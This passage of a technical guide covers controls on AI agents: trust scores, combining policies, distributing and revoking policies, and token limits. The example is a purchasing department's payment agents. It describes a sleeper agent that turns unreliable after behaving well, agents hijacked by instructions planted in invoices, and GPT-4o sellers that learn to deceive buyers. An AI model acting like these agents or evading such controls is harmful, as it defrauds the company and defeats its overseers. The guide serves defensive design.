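The θ values are thresholds that the deployer sets for each capability. To send a payment, for instance, an agent might need an overall score of 0.6 and a factual reliability score of 0.7. The system rechecks both conditions at every step and withdraws the capability as soon as either one fails.

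Two features keep politeness from making up for factual errors. First, low factual reliability pulls down the scores of the components that depend on it. Second, the overall score is a type of average that stays close to the lowest component. With five equally weighted components and the setting Nipu and colleagues used, it can be at most 31% higher than the lowest. Failures also count three times as much as successes, so an agent that passes 90% of its factual checks settles at a factual reliability score of 0.75. One that passes 30% settles at 0.125, which caps its overall score at about 0.16.

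Nipu and colleagues proved that this rule prevents an agent from keeping risky capabilities through agreeable behaviour alone. They then simulated a single "sleeper" agent numerically, without a language model. The agent was reliable for 80 steps, then passed only 30% of its factual checks while still behaving well. Over 400 runs, the system withdrew the risky capability an average of 3.1 steps after the change.

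The proof and the simulation both depend on checks that can detect the problem. The simulated agent was detected because it failed most of its factual checks, but a hijacked payment agent might answer every test question correctly and still send one payment to a criminal. Even the simulation's average delay of 3.1 steps would be long enough for a payment agent to make several transfers.

### Why a good record doesn't limit the next action

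The main objection to trust scores is that an agent's past conduct places no limit on what it does next. *Governance-as-a-Service* treats its score as an estimate of how likely the next action is to follow the rules, and acknowledges that this assumes past compliance predicts future compliance. The assumption is reasonable for an agent that makes occasional mistakes, but it fails when an attacker plants instructions in an invoice, because a thousand correct payments do not protect the agent from the next document it reads.

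In the same paper's decision table, a highly trusted agent that breaks a hard rule gets a warning and a lower score, while an agent with medium trust gets blocked for the same violation. This contradicts the main text, where every such violation is blocked regardless of trust. The main text's rule is the right one for payments, because a warning after a transfer doesn't recover the money.

A dishonest agent can also exploit a good score. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated an online market in which GPT-4o ran both the buyers and the sellers. Only the sellers knew the quality of their goods, and buyers relied on advertisements and past ratings. The sellers learned to exploit the rating system without being told to. Human sellers do this too, and those about to leave a market have little reason to protect their ratings. Lei and colleagues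 cite research on eBay that found a 44% rise in negative feedback before sellers left the site.

Deception fell when the market let sellers back their claims with a deposit. A buyer who received poor goods could pay a small fee to challenge the claim, and a seller who had lied lost the deposit. The deposit changes the seller's payoff from the next sale, whatever the seller's record. Like a fine, though, a deposit wouldn't restrain a hijacked payment agent.

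Other designs make trust harder to earn or quicker to lose. In *DynaTrust* (2026), trust grows slowly and collapses after one confirmed malicious action. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) keeps a separate score for each subject, so an agent with an excellent record in ordering would start from a neutral 0.5 in payments. For high-stakes decisions, it also uses a cautious estimate that penalises short records, giving 0.57 for five correct results out of five and 0.96 for 100 out of 100. These refinements reduce undeserved trust, but an agent's score still falls only after it does something wrong, whereas the $10,000 limit applies even to the first bad payment.

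Trust scores are safer when they can only take permissions away. In AGENTCAP, a high score never replaces another check. An agent starts at 0.8 and loses 30% of its current score with each refusal or other anomaly, so three in a row lower it to 0.56, 0.39 and then 0.27. By then the system has revoked all the agent's permissions and isolated it.

The published banking policy requires a trust score of 0.8 to send money, so a single refusal would stop an agent from making payments. By the system's formula, the agent would need about 80 normal actions to return from 0.56 to 0.8. An attacker could therefore send one fraudulent invoice and stop the department from paying its suppliers, even without stealing any money. A company that uses such scores should have a person review the first refusal promptly, so that the agent doesn't lose its permissions for long.

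### Which policy wins in a conflict

The payment agent is usually subject to several policies, from the company, the department and whoever set up the agent. When these policies conflict, the system needs a rule for choosing between them.

When rules conflict, SAGA follows the most specific one, so an owner can admit one agent from a company while blocking the rest. In an emergency, though, the purchasing manager might block every agent at a supplier's company and be surprised that an older rule naming the supplier's sales agent still lets that agent in. The manager has to find and change that rule too.

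*Governance-as-a-Service* instead ranks the possible outcomes from most to least severe (block, escalate, warn, allow) and applies the most severe one among the rules that match. A general block therefore works in an emergency. But if one rule blocks a payment and another sends it to a person for review, the payment is blocked and the person may never hear about it.

Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, combine the contents of the policies rather than choosing one of them. The combined policy takes the stricter value for each element. Leaving out two further elements, a general security level and a requirement to save usable work before the money runs out, their rule is:

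(T₁, D₁, B₁, h₁, E₁) ⊗ (T₂, D₂, B₂, h₂, E₂) = (T₁ ∩ T₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, min(B₁, B₂), h₁ ∨ h₂, E₁ ∪ E₂)

The agent gets only the tools (T) and data (D) that both policies permit, and the smaller of the two budgets (B). It needs human approval (h) if either policy requires it, and it has to log all the evidence (E) that either one demands. For the payment agent, the result might look like this:

| | Company policy | Department policy | Combined |
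|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Bank transfers, supplier register, email | Bank transfers, supplier register | Bank transfers, supplier register |
| Budget for an order | $25,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Human approval | Required for new suppliers | Not required | Required for new suppliers |
| Log | Amount and recipient | Order number | Amount, recipient and order number |

Tripathi and colleagues proved that the combined policy is at least as strict as each original, and no stricter than necessary to satisfy both. The system can combine the policies in any order and get the same result. A department's own rules therefore can't weaken the company's, so the department can add them without checking.

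The drawback is that nobody lower down can make an exception. If the department needs to spend $30,000 on a machine, it can't write a local rule to permit this, so the company has to change its policy. This inconvenience is worth accepting for payments, but SAGA's approach is more practical for low-risk matters, such as who may book a meeting.

Strict rules can also combine to forbid something that everyone meant to allow. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran their analysis program on a customer service policy with eight permissions and found that no agent could ever obtain permission to delete a customer's record, because one rule required the agent to hold another permission first and a second rule prohibited holding the two together. The program also checks for the opposite mistake, such as allowing an agent to both read sensitive data and send messages outside the company. Running a check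 like this before a policy takes effect is less trouble than discovering the problem when a supplier complains.

### Why permissions should narrow down a chain

The same principle applies when one agent delegates to another. If a helper could have wider permissions than the agent instructing it, that agent could use the helper to do things it isn't permitted to do itself. Tripathi and colleagues therefore give the helper only the tools and data that both agents may use, at the stricter of their two security levels. The helper needs human approval for an action if either agent would normally need it. AGENTCAP prevents a delegated token from having a larger budget or a later expiry time than the original. It also lowers the number of further handovers allowed at each step, which limits the length of the chain.

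Applied literally, this rule would stop the purchasing department from working. The planning agent has no access to the banking tool, so the tools it shares with the payment agent don't include bank transfers, and the payment agent could never pay anyone on the planning agent's behalf. Giving the planning agent access to the bank would solve this but remove a useful separation. It is better to give the planning agent an authority that it can pass on but can't use itself, covering payments of up to $10,000. The gate in front of the bank then accepts transfers only from the payment agent, and only within the authority it received.

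An agent with several helpers could hand out more money than it has unless the policy limits the total. Suppose the planning agent has $10,000 left and delegates to three payment agents at once. If the policy only prevents each helper's budget from exceeding the planning agent's, each could receive $10,000, and together they could spend $30,000. Tripathi and colleagues add a rule that what the agent keeps plus what it hands out can't exceed what it had. The system has to reserve each share before granting the next, or two simultaneous requests could claim the same money.

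They compared a system built on these rules with a conventional one that checked users' roles and lists of permitted tools. The test included 1,936 actions, of which 842 broke a policy.

| | Roles and tool lists | Policy algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-breaking actions stopped or held | 67.1% | 94.8% |
| Legitimate actions stopped or held | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Delegations that lowered the security level | 31 of 188 | 0 of 188 |
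| Tasks completed | 90.7% | 86.9% |
| Median time per check | 38 ms | 71 ms |

Tripathi and colleagues designed both the system and the test cases, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to other companies. The perfect result on delegation is less surprising, because the rules make a lower security level impossible if the software applies them correctly.

Tripathi and colleagues attribute the 44 policy-breaking actions the system missed to wrong or incomplete facts rather than to the way the policies combined. For example, some documents had the wrong confidentiality label, and some risky actions had no risk label. The system did worst on attempts to escape from a restricted environment, stopping 34 of 43, because its list of dangerous commands was incomplete.

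## Distributing policies and enforcing them

A new payment limit has no effect until the gate in front of the bank applies it. The gate can send each request to a central decision point or check it against a local copy of the policy.

### Central and local decisions

Suppose finance lowers the limit from $10,000 to $5,000 at noon. If the gate checks each payment with a central decision point, it refuses the next $8,000 payment. If it uses its own copy of the policy, which it refreshes every ten minutes and last refreshed at 11:55, it keeps approving $8,000 payments until 12:05. But a gate with its own copy can keep working while the central service is down.

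Central decisions are also slower. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* reports that, in tests on an online shop run by five agents, enforcement typically took 127 milliseconds, compared with 340 milliseconds when everything went through a central point. The test system ran on a single cluster of three machines, so these figures exclude the delay in reaching a distant data centre. Even so, the difference matters little for an agent that spends several seconds planning each step. Availability is usually a better reason than speed to decide locally.

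*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) combines the two arrangements by managing policies centrally but making decisions and placing gates next to the agents and tools. Finance would still write each rule once, and the bank's gate would apply it without sending a request elsewhere.

This doesn't work for every rule. The cap of $15,000 per supplier per day depends on a running total, and if two gates each kept their own count, a supplier could receive $30,000. Either one place has to keep the total or each gate has to get a fixed share of the cap. *Faramesh* also requires every copy of an organisation's policy to agree, or the same request could get different answers from different copies. When the copies can't agree, the system refuses or postpones the action.

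### Signed and numbered versions

A gate that accepts new rules over a network has to confirm who issued them. The governance agent can sign each version with a private key, and the gates can reject any version without a valid signature. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a similar process for tool requests. Fixed rules check each request's format, permissions and age before the system signs it, and the signing key stays in protected hardware, where the language model can't access it. The checks for a policy would include a finance manager's approval.

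An attacker could send the bank's gate last year's policy, with a $25,000 limit, and its signature would still be valid. Each version therefore needs a number, and a gate should refuse any version with a lower number than the one it has. To return to an earlier policy, finance reissues the old text under a higher number.

A gate should compare version numbers in the same step that installs the policy, so that nothing can change in between. An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025 showed what can happen when the steps are separate. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), several independent programs updated the network addresses of the DynamoDB database by applying a series of plans. One program checked that its plan was newer than the current one, but was then badly delayed. Meanwhile, a second program applied a much newer plan and started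 deleting old ones. The first program, relying on its earlier check, overwrote the new plan with its old one, which the second program then deleted. This left the database's main address in one region empty, and customers there had trouble connecting for nearly three hours.

### Staged release

A policy can have a valid signature and version number and still be wrong. In a staged release, a new version goes to a few gates first and spreads further only if those gates keep working normally. If errors rise, the system restores the last good version.

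Operators can also test a policy before enforcing it. The control system in *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) has an "observe" mode, which records the requests that a policy would block but lets them through. Finance could run the daily cap in this mode for a week, with the existing limits still in force, to see whether the cap would block any legitimate orders.

Staged release failed twice in October 2025 at Azure Front Door, the Microsoft service that directs internet traffic to customers' applications. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) explain in *Azure Front Door* that the release system blocked the first faulty configuration, but engineers bypassed the block during a manual clean-up and let the fault through. The second passed every health check because it crashed the servers only later, during a background task. By then it had spread worldwide, and the system had saved it as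 the "last known good" version. Reloading the configurations from scratch took about four and a half hours.

Microsoft has since slowed these releases, which now take about 45 minutes instead of five to ten. Servers now finish processing a configuration before they report that it works, and engineers can return to any earlier good version with one click. Microsoft also planned to add an isolated process called the Food Taster to each server. It would load every new configuration before the programs that serve customers do.

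A faulty payment policy might cause no trouble until the end of the month, when most invoices fall due. Finance should therefore keep several earlier versions and not treat a trouble-free first hour as proof that a new version works.

### The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025

Google's Service Control checks that each request to the company's cloud services is authorized and within the customer's quota, much as a governance agent's decision point would. It runs separately in each region and reads policies from a regional database. But Google copied policy changes between these databases almost instantly, so one bad record could reach every region.

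Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from a Google customer, reprints Google's incident report in full. The report gives this sequence, in Pacific time:

- **29 May:** Google adds a new type of quota check to Service Control and releases the code region by region. No existing policy uses the new check, so the faulty part of the code never runs.
- **12 June, about 10:45 a.m.:** A policy change with blank fields enters the regional databases and spreads worldwide within seconds. Service Control tries to read the blank fields and crashes repeatedly in every region.
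- **Within 2 minutes:** Engineers start investigating.
- **Within 10 minutes:** They find the cause and begin preparing an off switch that Google had built for the new check.
- **About 25 minutes:** The switch is ready to roll out.
- **Within 40 minutes:** The rollout is complete, and smaller regions begin to recover.
- **Up to 2 hours 40 minutes:** In us-central1, one of the larger regions, the restarting programs overload the policy database. Engineers have to limit restarts and send some of the load elsewhere.

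According to a notice from Google (2025), the incident lasted three hours in total and affected more than 70 cloud products, along with Gmail, Calendar and Meet. Programs already running on rented machines were not affected.

The new code didn't handle errors properly, so a blank field crashed the whole service instead of just causing an error. It also had no feature flag, a setting that would have let Google turn the check on gradually, starting with its own projects. Google believes a flag would have exposed the fault before it reached customers. Google also didn't release policy data in stages. The restarting programs overloaded the database because they didn't wait for random intervals before contacting it.

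Google froze changes to Service Control and manual policy pushes while it made repairs. It promised to spread global data in steps, with enough time to detect problems, and to keep new features in critical programs off by default. It also promised random waits after restarts, better testing, and monitoring that keeps working when Google Cloud is down. The outage had taken down Google's status page, so the first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began. Google also said it would make Service Control fail open, so that requests still go through when one of its checks breaks.

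### Separate channels for policies and revocations

Rolling out the policy gradually would probably have confined Google's outage to a small area. But a gradual rollout is dangerous when a company has to withdraw a permission. If a revocation took 45 minutes to reach the bank's gate, a hijacked payment agent could keep sending money during that time.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for websites, faced the same conflict. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), configuration changes could reach 90% of its servers within seconds, and faulty changes caused two major outages, in November and December 2025. The December change was part of an urgent effort to protect customers from a vulnerability in React, a popular framework for building websites. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant release is useful in many cases but rarely necessary. By 2026, it was releasing most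 of its internal configuration changes in stages.

A governance agent can reserve the fast route for revocations:

| | Policy channel | Revocation channel |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Complete policies | The identifier of an agent or token, and an order to refuse it |
| Possible effect | Adds or removes permissions | Only removes permissions |
| Speed | Hours or days, in stages | Seconds, to every gate at once |
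| Checks | Tests, human approval, a trial period and automatic return to the last good version | A valid signature, a fixed format, and a cap on how many agents one person can stop |

A revocation can also do damage. Stopping the payment agent by mistake, for example, leaves suppliers unpaid. The cap limits how far such a mistake can spread, and a second person can approve an order that exceeds it. A gate that receives a garbled revocation should raise an alarm and keep running. The company can test the revocation channel every day by revoking a dummy agent, so it doesn't discover a fault like Google's during an emergency. Restoring an agent's permissions should go through the policy channel, and staff shouldn't use the revocation channel to rush ordinary changes past the checks.

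People also need a way to reach the system when the governance agent breaks. During Cloudflare's outages, its security systems kept staff from the tools they needed for repairs. The company has since built backup access for 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using such access in April 2026.

### Checking authority when an action takes effect

A fast revocation can still arrive after the decision point has approved an action. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent whose order is approved under version 41 of its authority and then waits in a queue. New evidence about the agent's reliability lowers its trading limit, which creates version 42. The gate will reject the order if it checks the version when the order leaves the queue, but will send it if it relies on the earlier approval. A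 gate that checked only for policy changes would miss the problem, because nobody has edited a policy.

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares three options for when to check authority: when a job starts, each time an agent retrieves data, or before results go back to the user. A single check at the start is simple but soon goes out of date. Checking at every retrieval is correct, but a job can then fail halfway and leave work to undo.

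Salas (2026), in *Authority at Commit Time*, argues that the check should come at the point where an action would affect the outside world, because no later correction can make a payment or a sent message not have happened. An agent's output is therefore only a proposal. For an $8,000 bracket payment, the process would run like this:

1. The payment agent submits the proposal with a list of what it relied on, including the versions of the policy, the supplier's record and the model.
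2. The central service compares the list with the current versions. If the supplier has since failed its check, the service rejects the payment and the agent has to start again from current information. A change to an unrelated supplier makes no difference.
3. The service checks the proposal itself against the current rules.
4. In a single step, it records its approval, reserves a unique number for the payment, and queues the order to pay.
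5. A separate program sends the payment. If the agent never receives a reply and tries again, the service recognises the number and returns the earlier answer, so the supplier doesn't get paid twice.

A short gap remains between steps 4 and 5, but it no longer includes the time the agent spent working. The drawback is that agents sometimes discard hours of work, and an outage of the central service delays all payments.

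The process also depends on agents having no other way to reach the bank. In one test, Salas had programs use their own credentials to carry out eight actions without approval. The central service's records did not include them. Comparing those records with the outside system's log revealed all eight within about 130 milliseconds, but only after they had happened. A company can compare its records with its bank statements in the same way, but it should still keep the bank credentials away from the agents.

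Some systems can't send every action through the centre, for instance because they have to work while disconnected. For these systems, Salas tested a fallback in which three local gateways used stored information to approve actions. The gateways coordinated through etcd, a small database that runs on several machines and needs a majority of them to agree. In the healthy run, the gateways carried out 60 actions, none of them out of date, early or duplicated.

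Salas then gave a gateway a clock that was wrong by more than the design allowed. A gateway that relied only on the time let an action through 25.6 milliseconds before the scheduled moment. When the database lost its majority, no improper action went through, but recovery took 545 milliseconds, which missed the 500-millisecond deadline Salas had set in advance.

These misses are tiny, and the tests used local processes rather than a wide-area network. But a clock running five minutes fast could cause a gateway to apply a rule five minutes early. Salas recommends central approval wherever every action can pass through it, and local approval only for actions that must continue without it.

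### Failing closed and failing open

When a gate can't reach the governance agent, it can fail closed and refuse the action, or fail open and allow it. Failing open gives an attacker a reason to cut the connection, but failing closed lets an attacker stop the company's work by cutting it.

*Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry* tested a similar choice, between failing closed and failing open when the system couldn't trust its records of what agents were doing. When attackers forged records, 1.3% of attacks got through if the system failed closed and 18.4% if it failed open. Failing closed reduced availability by 8.2%. When agents left records out, 7.7% of the omissions got past the system in both modes, so failing closed reduced availability by 11.5% without catching any more of them. The system failed closed only for high-risk operations, which were 18% of all operations.

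Cloudflare's revised procedures add an option called "fail stale". If a new configuration is unusable, its systems keep the last good one, and they fail open or closed only if that is missing. This suits a faulty policy update better than a lost connection, because an old copy won't include the latest revocations.

Google's promise to fail open is reasonable for quotas, where the likely harm is that some customers use more than their share. Failing open at the bank's gate could let a hijacked agent pay anyone. A builder should also check the default setting, because the product described in *No Decision Without a Record* fails open and logs the action unless someone changes it, although its documentation recommends failing closed wherever a policy is meant to block actions. Disconnecting the governance agent during a trial is an easy way to find out whether the gates fail open or closed.

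A few actions should work even when everything else fails closed. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a control system for robots, approves a small set of emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous grip or calling for human help. The purchasing department needs a similar list:

| Action | If the gate can't reach the governance agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a supplier | Fail closed. Hold the payment and check it again after reconnecting. | The company may not get the money back. |
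| Change a supplier's bank details | Fail closed | A false account number would misdirect later payments. |
| Delegate authority or raise a limit | Fail closed | The new permission could outlast the outage. |
| Send confidential data outside the company | Fail closed | Nobody can undo the disclosure. |
| Place an order | Fail closed. Staff can place urgent orders themselves. | An order commits the company to pay. |
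| Look up a supplier in public records | May fail open, with a log | The result can't release a payment while the bank's gate is closed. |
| Draft an order or match invoices to orders | May fail open, with a log | Staff can correct the work before anything leaves the company. |
| Cancel a queued payment, pause an agent or alert finance | Allow under rules approved in advance | A mistaken pause causes delay, but blocking a necessary one could cost money. |

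## Limiting what a revoked agent can still do

A fast revocation channel shortens the time a revoked agent can keep acting, but can't reduce it to zero. A token is a copy of a permission that was valid when the governance agent issued it. If finance withdraws the payment agent's authority at noon, the token doesn't change. *Provable Authority* (2026) points out that a signature and an expiry date show that an issuer granted a credential and that nobody has altered it, but they can't show whether the issuer has since revoked it. The bank's gate has to receive notice of the revocation separately, and it accepts the token until then.

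In one older remedy, the issuer publishes a list of cancelled credentials, but a gate that downloads the list once a day may be a day behind. In another, the gate checks a token with the issuer when an agent presents it. *OAuth Introspection* (Richer, 2015) sets out a standard way to do this for OAuth, a common system for giving programs access to accounts. The issuer's reply states whether the token is active, but each check takes time, so gates often reuse an earlier reply.

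The third remedy is to make tokens expire quickly and refuse to renew them after a revocation. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests a lifetime of about five minutes. According to the paper, revocation is extremely hard or even impossible if gates check tokens entirely offline.

OAuth tokens often last up to an hour, and an agent can do a lot in that time. In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, Deochake (2026) shut down an agent while the five GPT-4o-mini workers it directed were making tool calls in a test environment. The workers still held one-hour tokens and made 175 more calls in the next 44.7 seconds. At that rate, they would have made about 14,000 calls by the time the tokens expired.

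*Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls revocation a critical and largely unsolved problem when agents pass tokens down a chain. It suggests capping how many times an agent can use a credential, to limit the damage if revocation comes late. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (March 2026) turns this suggestion into a formal bound and compares it with the older remedies in a simulation.

### Four methods and their bounds

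*The Bureaucracy of Speed* takes its approach from computer hardware. A processor with several cores keeps copies of the same data near each core, and its designers need rules for when a core must stop using an old copy. Tokens raise the same problem, because each is a stored copy of a permission that may have changed. The paper works out how many unauthorized actions an agent could take after a revocation, using five quantities:

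- **v** is the agent's speed, in actions per unit of time.
- **d** is the network delay before news from the governance agent arrives.
- **c** is the interval between checks on a token's status.
- **T** is the token's lifetime.
- **n** is the operation budget, the number of actions an agent can take before it needs a new token.

With immediate notice, the governance agent sends each revocation as soon as it makes it. The notice takes time d to arrive. Until then, the revoked agent keeps working at speed v, so it can take v × d unauthorized actions.

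With checking on use, the system checks a token's status when the agent acts, then relies on the answer for a period c. In the worst case, the token is revoked just after the system receives the answer "valid". The agent can then keep acting for c plus the delay d in getting the next answer, which gives v × (c + d).

Tokens that expire after a fixed time require no revocation notices or checks. In the worst case, a token is issued moments before the revocation, and the agent can use it for its full lifetime T. An agent that performs v operations per unit of time can then perform up to v × T operations after it is revoked.

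A token that expires by number of uses stops working after n actions. The agent then has to ask for another, and the governance agent refuses if the agent has been revoked. A revoked agent can therefore take at most n more actions, even if it received its token just before the revocation.

In the paper's main simulation, a sales agent updates customer records at v = 100 actions per "tick", the simulation's unit of time. The governance agent revokes the sales agent's authority at the start.

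| Method | Settings | Bound | Unauthorized actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate notice | d = 5 | v × d | 500 |
| Checking on use | c = 23, d = 1 | v × (c + d) | 2,400 |
| Expiry by time | T = 60 | v × T | 6,000 |
| Expiry by number of uses | n = 50 | n | 50 |

At 1,000 actions a tick, the bounds for the three time-based methods would be ten times higher. The use limit would still allow only 50 actions, because a faster agent reaches its limit sooner.

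A use limit forces a revoked agent back to the governance agent, where it discovers the revocation. A rate limit might slow the agent to ten actions a tick, but the agent would keep a working token and its total number of actions would continue to grow.

### Testing the result

The 120-fold gap between 6,000 and 50 depends on the settings, since a token lifetime of half a tick would also have allowed 50 actions. The sales agent always takes 100 actions a tick, so the match between the bounds and the results mainly confirms that the program follows the formulas. The calculation uses a network delay of 5 for immediate notice but only 1 for checking on use. With a delay of 5 for both, the bound for checking on use would be 2,800.

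Use limits help much less with slow agents. In a banking scenario with ten agents, each acting in about half the ticks, immediate notice allowed 14.9 unauthorized actions on average. Expiry after a set time allowed 29.9, expiry after a set number of uses 32.3, and checking on use 35.3. The time limit did well partly because the tokens had only 20 ticks left when the revocation came.

A limit of n uses is tighter than a time limit T only when the agent would take more than n actions in that time, which means its rate of actions v is greater than n/T. Deochake's workers each made about 0.8 calls a second, so a one-minute token would have stopped each of them after about 47 calls, slightly sooner than a limit of 50 uses. The use limit matters more when a script makes calls in bulk, whether the agent wrote the script or a thief is running it with a stolen token. A token with both limits, like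 SAGA's, allows n or v × T actions, whichever is smaller.

The ranking changed again in a third scenario, in which an agent suddenly sped up to 12 actions a tick and the system revoked its authority automatically. Checking on use allowed 10.8 unauthorized actions, a budget of 100 uses allowed 16, and immediate notice allowed 108. The notice took ten ticks to arrive, while agents that checked for themselves usually learned of the revocation sooner. Expiry by time allowed 2,951 because the tokens were still valid when the simulation ended.

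The bound of n uses also applies to each permission separately, so with n = 50, three revoked agents with four permissions each could still make 3 × 4 × 50 = 600 calls. An agent could raise this total by collecting tokens before revocation, so the governance agent has to limit how many unused tokens an agent can hold.

A more serious limitation is that the bound counts actions regardless of how much harm each one does. One call can delete a database or send $10,000 to a criminal. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* acknowledges that an attacker could choose the n most damaging actions available and leaves that problem open.

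In the simulation, the agent's own software keeps the count, but in a real system the gate must keep it, because an attacker who controls the agent could ignore the limit. If there are several gates, they must share one count or split the limit between them, as with the daily cap on payments to a supplier.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) used a shared database to make sure that each approval works only once. Reserving an approval was fast, typically taking 3.2 milliseconds, but it required contacting a central service for every action. A gate that does this might as well check for revocation at the same time, which makes the use limit mainly a backup.

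A smaller budget also makes the agent depend more on the governance agent. With n = 50, the agent needs a renewal once every 50 actions, and with n = 1 it needs one for every action. If the governance agent goes down, an agent with 40 uses left may be able to finish its task, while one with single-use tokens has to stop.

The simulation covered at most ten agents and chains of up to three handovers, with no lost messages and no attackers. The author works at Okta, an identity company that makes a similar argument about the speed of agents in its marketing, such as *Are you AI-ready?*, and a commercial version of the system is in development. These commercial interests are a reason to be cautious about the choice of scenarios. The bound itself requires little trust in the author, since a token limited to n uses can't be used more often if the gate counts correctly.

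### Choosing limits for the two agents

A company can set n by dividing the loss it could accept by the worst loss from one action. The payment agent can lose up to $10,000 in one transfer. If finance could tolerate losing one such payment but not two, n has to be 1. With n = 50, one token could authorize up to $500,000 in payments, although the daily cap and the supplier register would restrict those payments.

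The credential manager Vault already supports single-use tokens. HashiCorp's Vault documentation, *Token authentication*, explains that Vault revokes a token with a use limit after its last use, so a token with a use count of one works for a single request. Vault tokens can also have a lifetime, which still matters for tokens that an agent never uses. Without one, a thief could keep a single-use payment token for months.

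The payment policy's existing terms, one transfer and 30 seconds, are therefore sensible. The governance agent should also issue only one payment token at a time, and the gate should check for revocation just before the money leaves. In He and Yu's tests, fetching the current revocation status typically took 2.4 milliseconds, too little to matter for a payment. A 2026 draft circulated through the IETF similarly combines short lifetimes for all tokens with real-time revocation checks for sensitive operations.

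The limit of one payment can fail if the bank doesn't reply, because a retry with a new token could pay the supplier twice. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that an unknown outcome affects whether the agent may retry and whether the system can release the amount it reserved. The governance agent should not issue the payment agent another token for that order until it has confirmed the result with the bank.

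Token limits also don't affect work that another system has already accepted. According to *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), that system may never check the token again. For example, if a bank has scheduled a transfer for Friday, someone has to cancel it separately.

The supplier-checking agent needs different limits for different actions. Suppose a check takes two minutes and up to 15 look-ups in the company's confidential supplier files. A token with 20 uses and a five-minute lifetime leaves some room for delays, and the agent needs to contact the governance agent only once per check. A much longer lifetime would mostly help someone who stole the token. The Cloud Security Alliance describes agents that finish tasks in two minutes but hold 15-minute tokens, so each token stays valid for 13 minutes after the work ends.

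After a revocation, the agent could read at most 20 more files with that token. Revoking the token also wouldn't erase what the agent had already read. If 20 confidential files would be too many to expose, the company should lower the limit.

Recording that a supplier has passed its check is riskier than reading a file, because a false result could release a payment to a fraudster. Recording a result therefore needs its own single-use permission.

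| | Send a payment | Look up a supplier's file | Record a check result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Payment agent | Supplier-checking agent | Supplier-checking agent |
| Uses (n) | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Lifetime (T) | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Revocation check | Before every payment | When issuing each token | Before every result |
| Most it can do with one token if the revocation notice never arrives | One payment of up to $10,000 | 20 look-ups | One false result |
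| If the governance agent is down | Stop | Use the remaining look-ups, then stop | Stop |

Some platforms don't allow credential lifetimes as short as 30 seconds. He and Yu found that the temporary AWS credentials they used had a minimum lifetime of 900 seconds (15 minutes). Their broker holds those credentials and makes the calls on the agent's behalf, so the agent never has them. A company that gave such credentials directly to its agents would lose the benefit of a 30-second policy.

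For longer tasks, Deochake proposes a form of time-based expiry that doesn't require gates to contact a central service. A helper agent's credential works only alongside a recent "heartbeat", a signed message from the agent that delegated the task. With a heartbeat every 10 seconds and a maximum age of 30 seconds, the helper loses access within 40 seconds of the last heartbeat, plus any clock error. This works even if the network fails, because nobody has to deliver a revocation.

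In Deochake's live test, which used shorter settings, the five workers made 48 calls in the 11.9 seconds after the shutdown and none after that. One worker received a planted instruction to ignore authentication errors. It kept trying, but the system refused all ten attempts.

However, lost heartbeats can block legitimate agents. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats were lost, gates wrongly refused 0.15% of requests with the 30-second limit and 1.11% with a 10-second limit. Heartbeats also do not protect against an attacker who steals the key that signs them. In that case, the gates need a notice to reject that key.

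### Measuring the real delay

The bounds for immediate notice and checking on use depend on the network delay, which a company has to measure for itself. A screen that says "revoked" may only mean that the governance agent has sent the notice. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. It places a notice in the queue for delivery.
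3. The receiving system acknowledges the notice.
4. That system checks and stores it.
5. Every gate starts refusing the agent and confirms this.
6. No further action by the agent takes effect during a set period.

In one test, the process stalled after the fourth stage. An identity server sent revocations to two receivers, each responsible for four gates. One receiver acknowledged and stored the notice but couldn't pass it on to its gates. Of the 225 calls in the test, 112 reached those gates. The gates let all 112 through, and each one changed a file or a database record. When delivery worked normally, the gates refused all 225 calls.

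The figure of 112 reflects how Liu and colleagues divided the calls between gates, so it isn't an estimate of how often revocations fail. But it undermines the bound for immediate notice, which assumes that the notice arrives. If the notice doesn't arrive, only the token's own limits or a separate check will stop the agent.

The daily test of the revocation channel, in which the company revokes a dummy agent, can also measure the delay:

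1. List every gate that accepts the agent's tokens, including backup gates.
2. Give the dummy agent a test bank account and fake supplier files. For this measurement, use tokens with a long lifetime and a high use limit, so that they don't run out first.
3. Have it make ten harmless calls a second through each gate. At that rate, the measurement is accurate to about a tenth of a second.
4. Revoke its authority and note the exact time.
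5. Find the last call from each gate that took effect, using the records of the test account and the files. The gates' own logs may be wrong.
6. Repeat the test with normal token limits while blocking the notice to one gate. The calls through that gate should stop when the token expires or runs out of uses.

A trial tests the gate only if the agent makes a call after the revocation. In some of Liu and colleagues' trials with a live agent, the agent stopped before making another call, and they recorded those trials separately instead of counting them as successes.

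The company should plan for the delay at its slowest gate. The broker described by He and Yu checked for revocations every five seconds, and the delay before a revocation took effect averaged 2.6 seconds but reached 5.2. If a thief's script used the supplier-checking agent's token to make 100 look-ups a second, a 5.2-second delay would expose up to 520 files, but the 20-use limit would cap that at 20.

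## Working out which agents and tasks a revocation reaches

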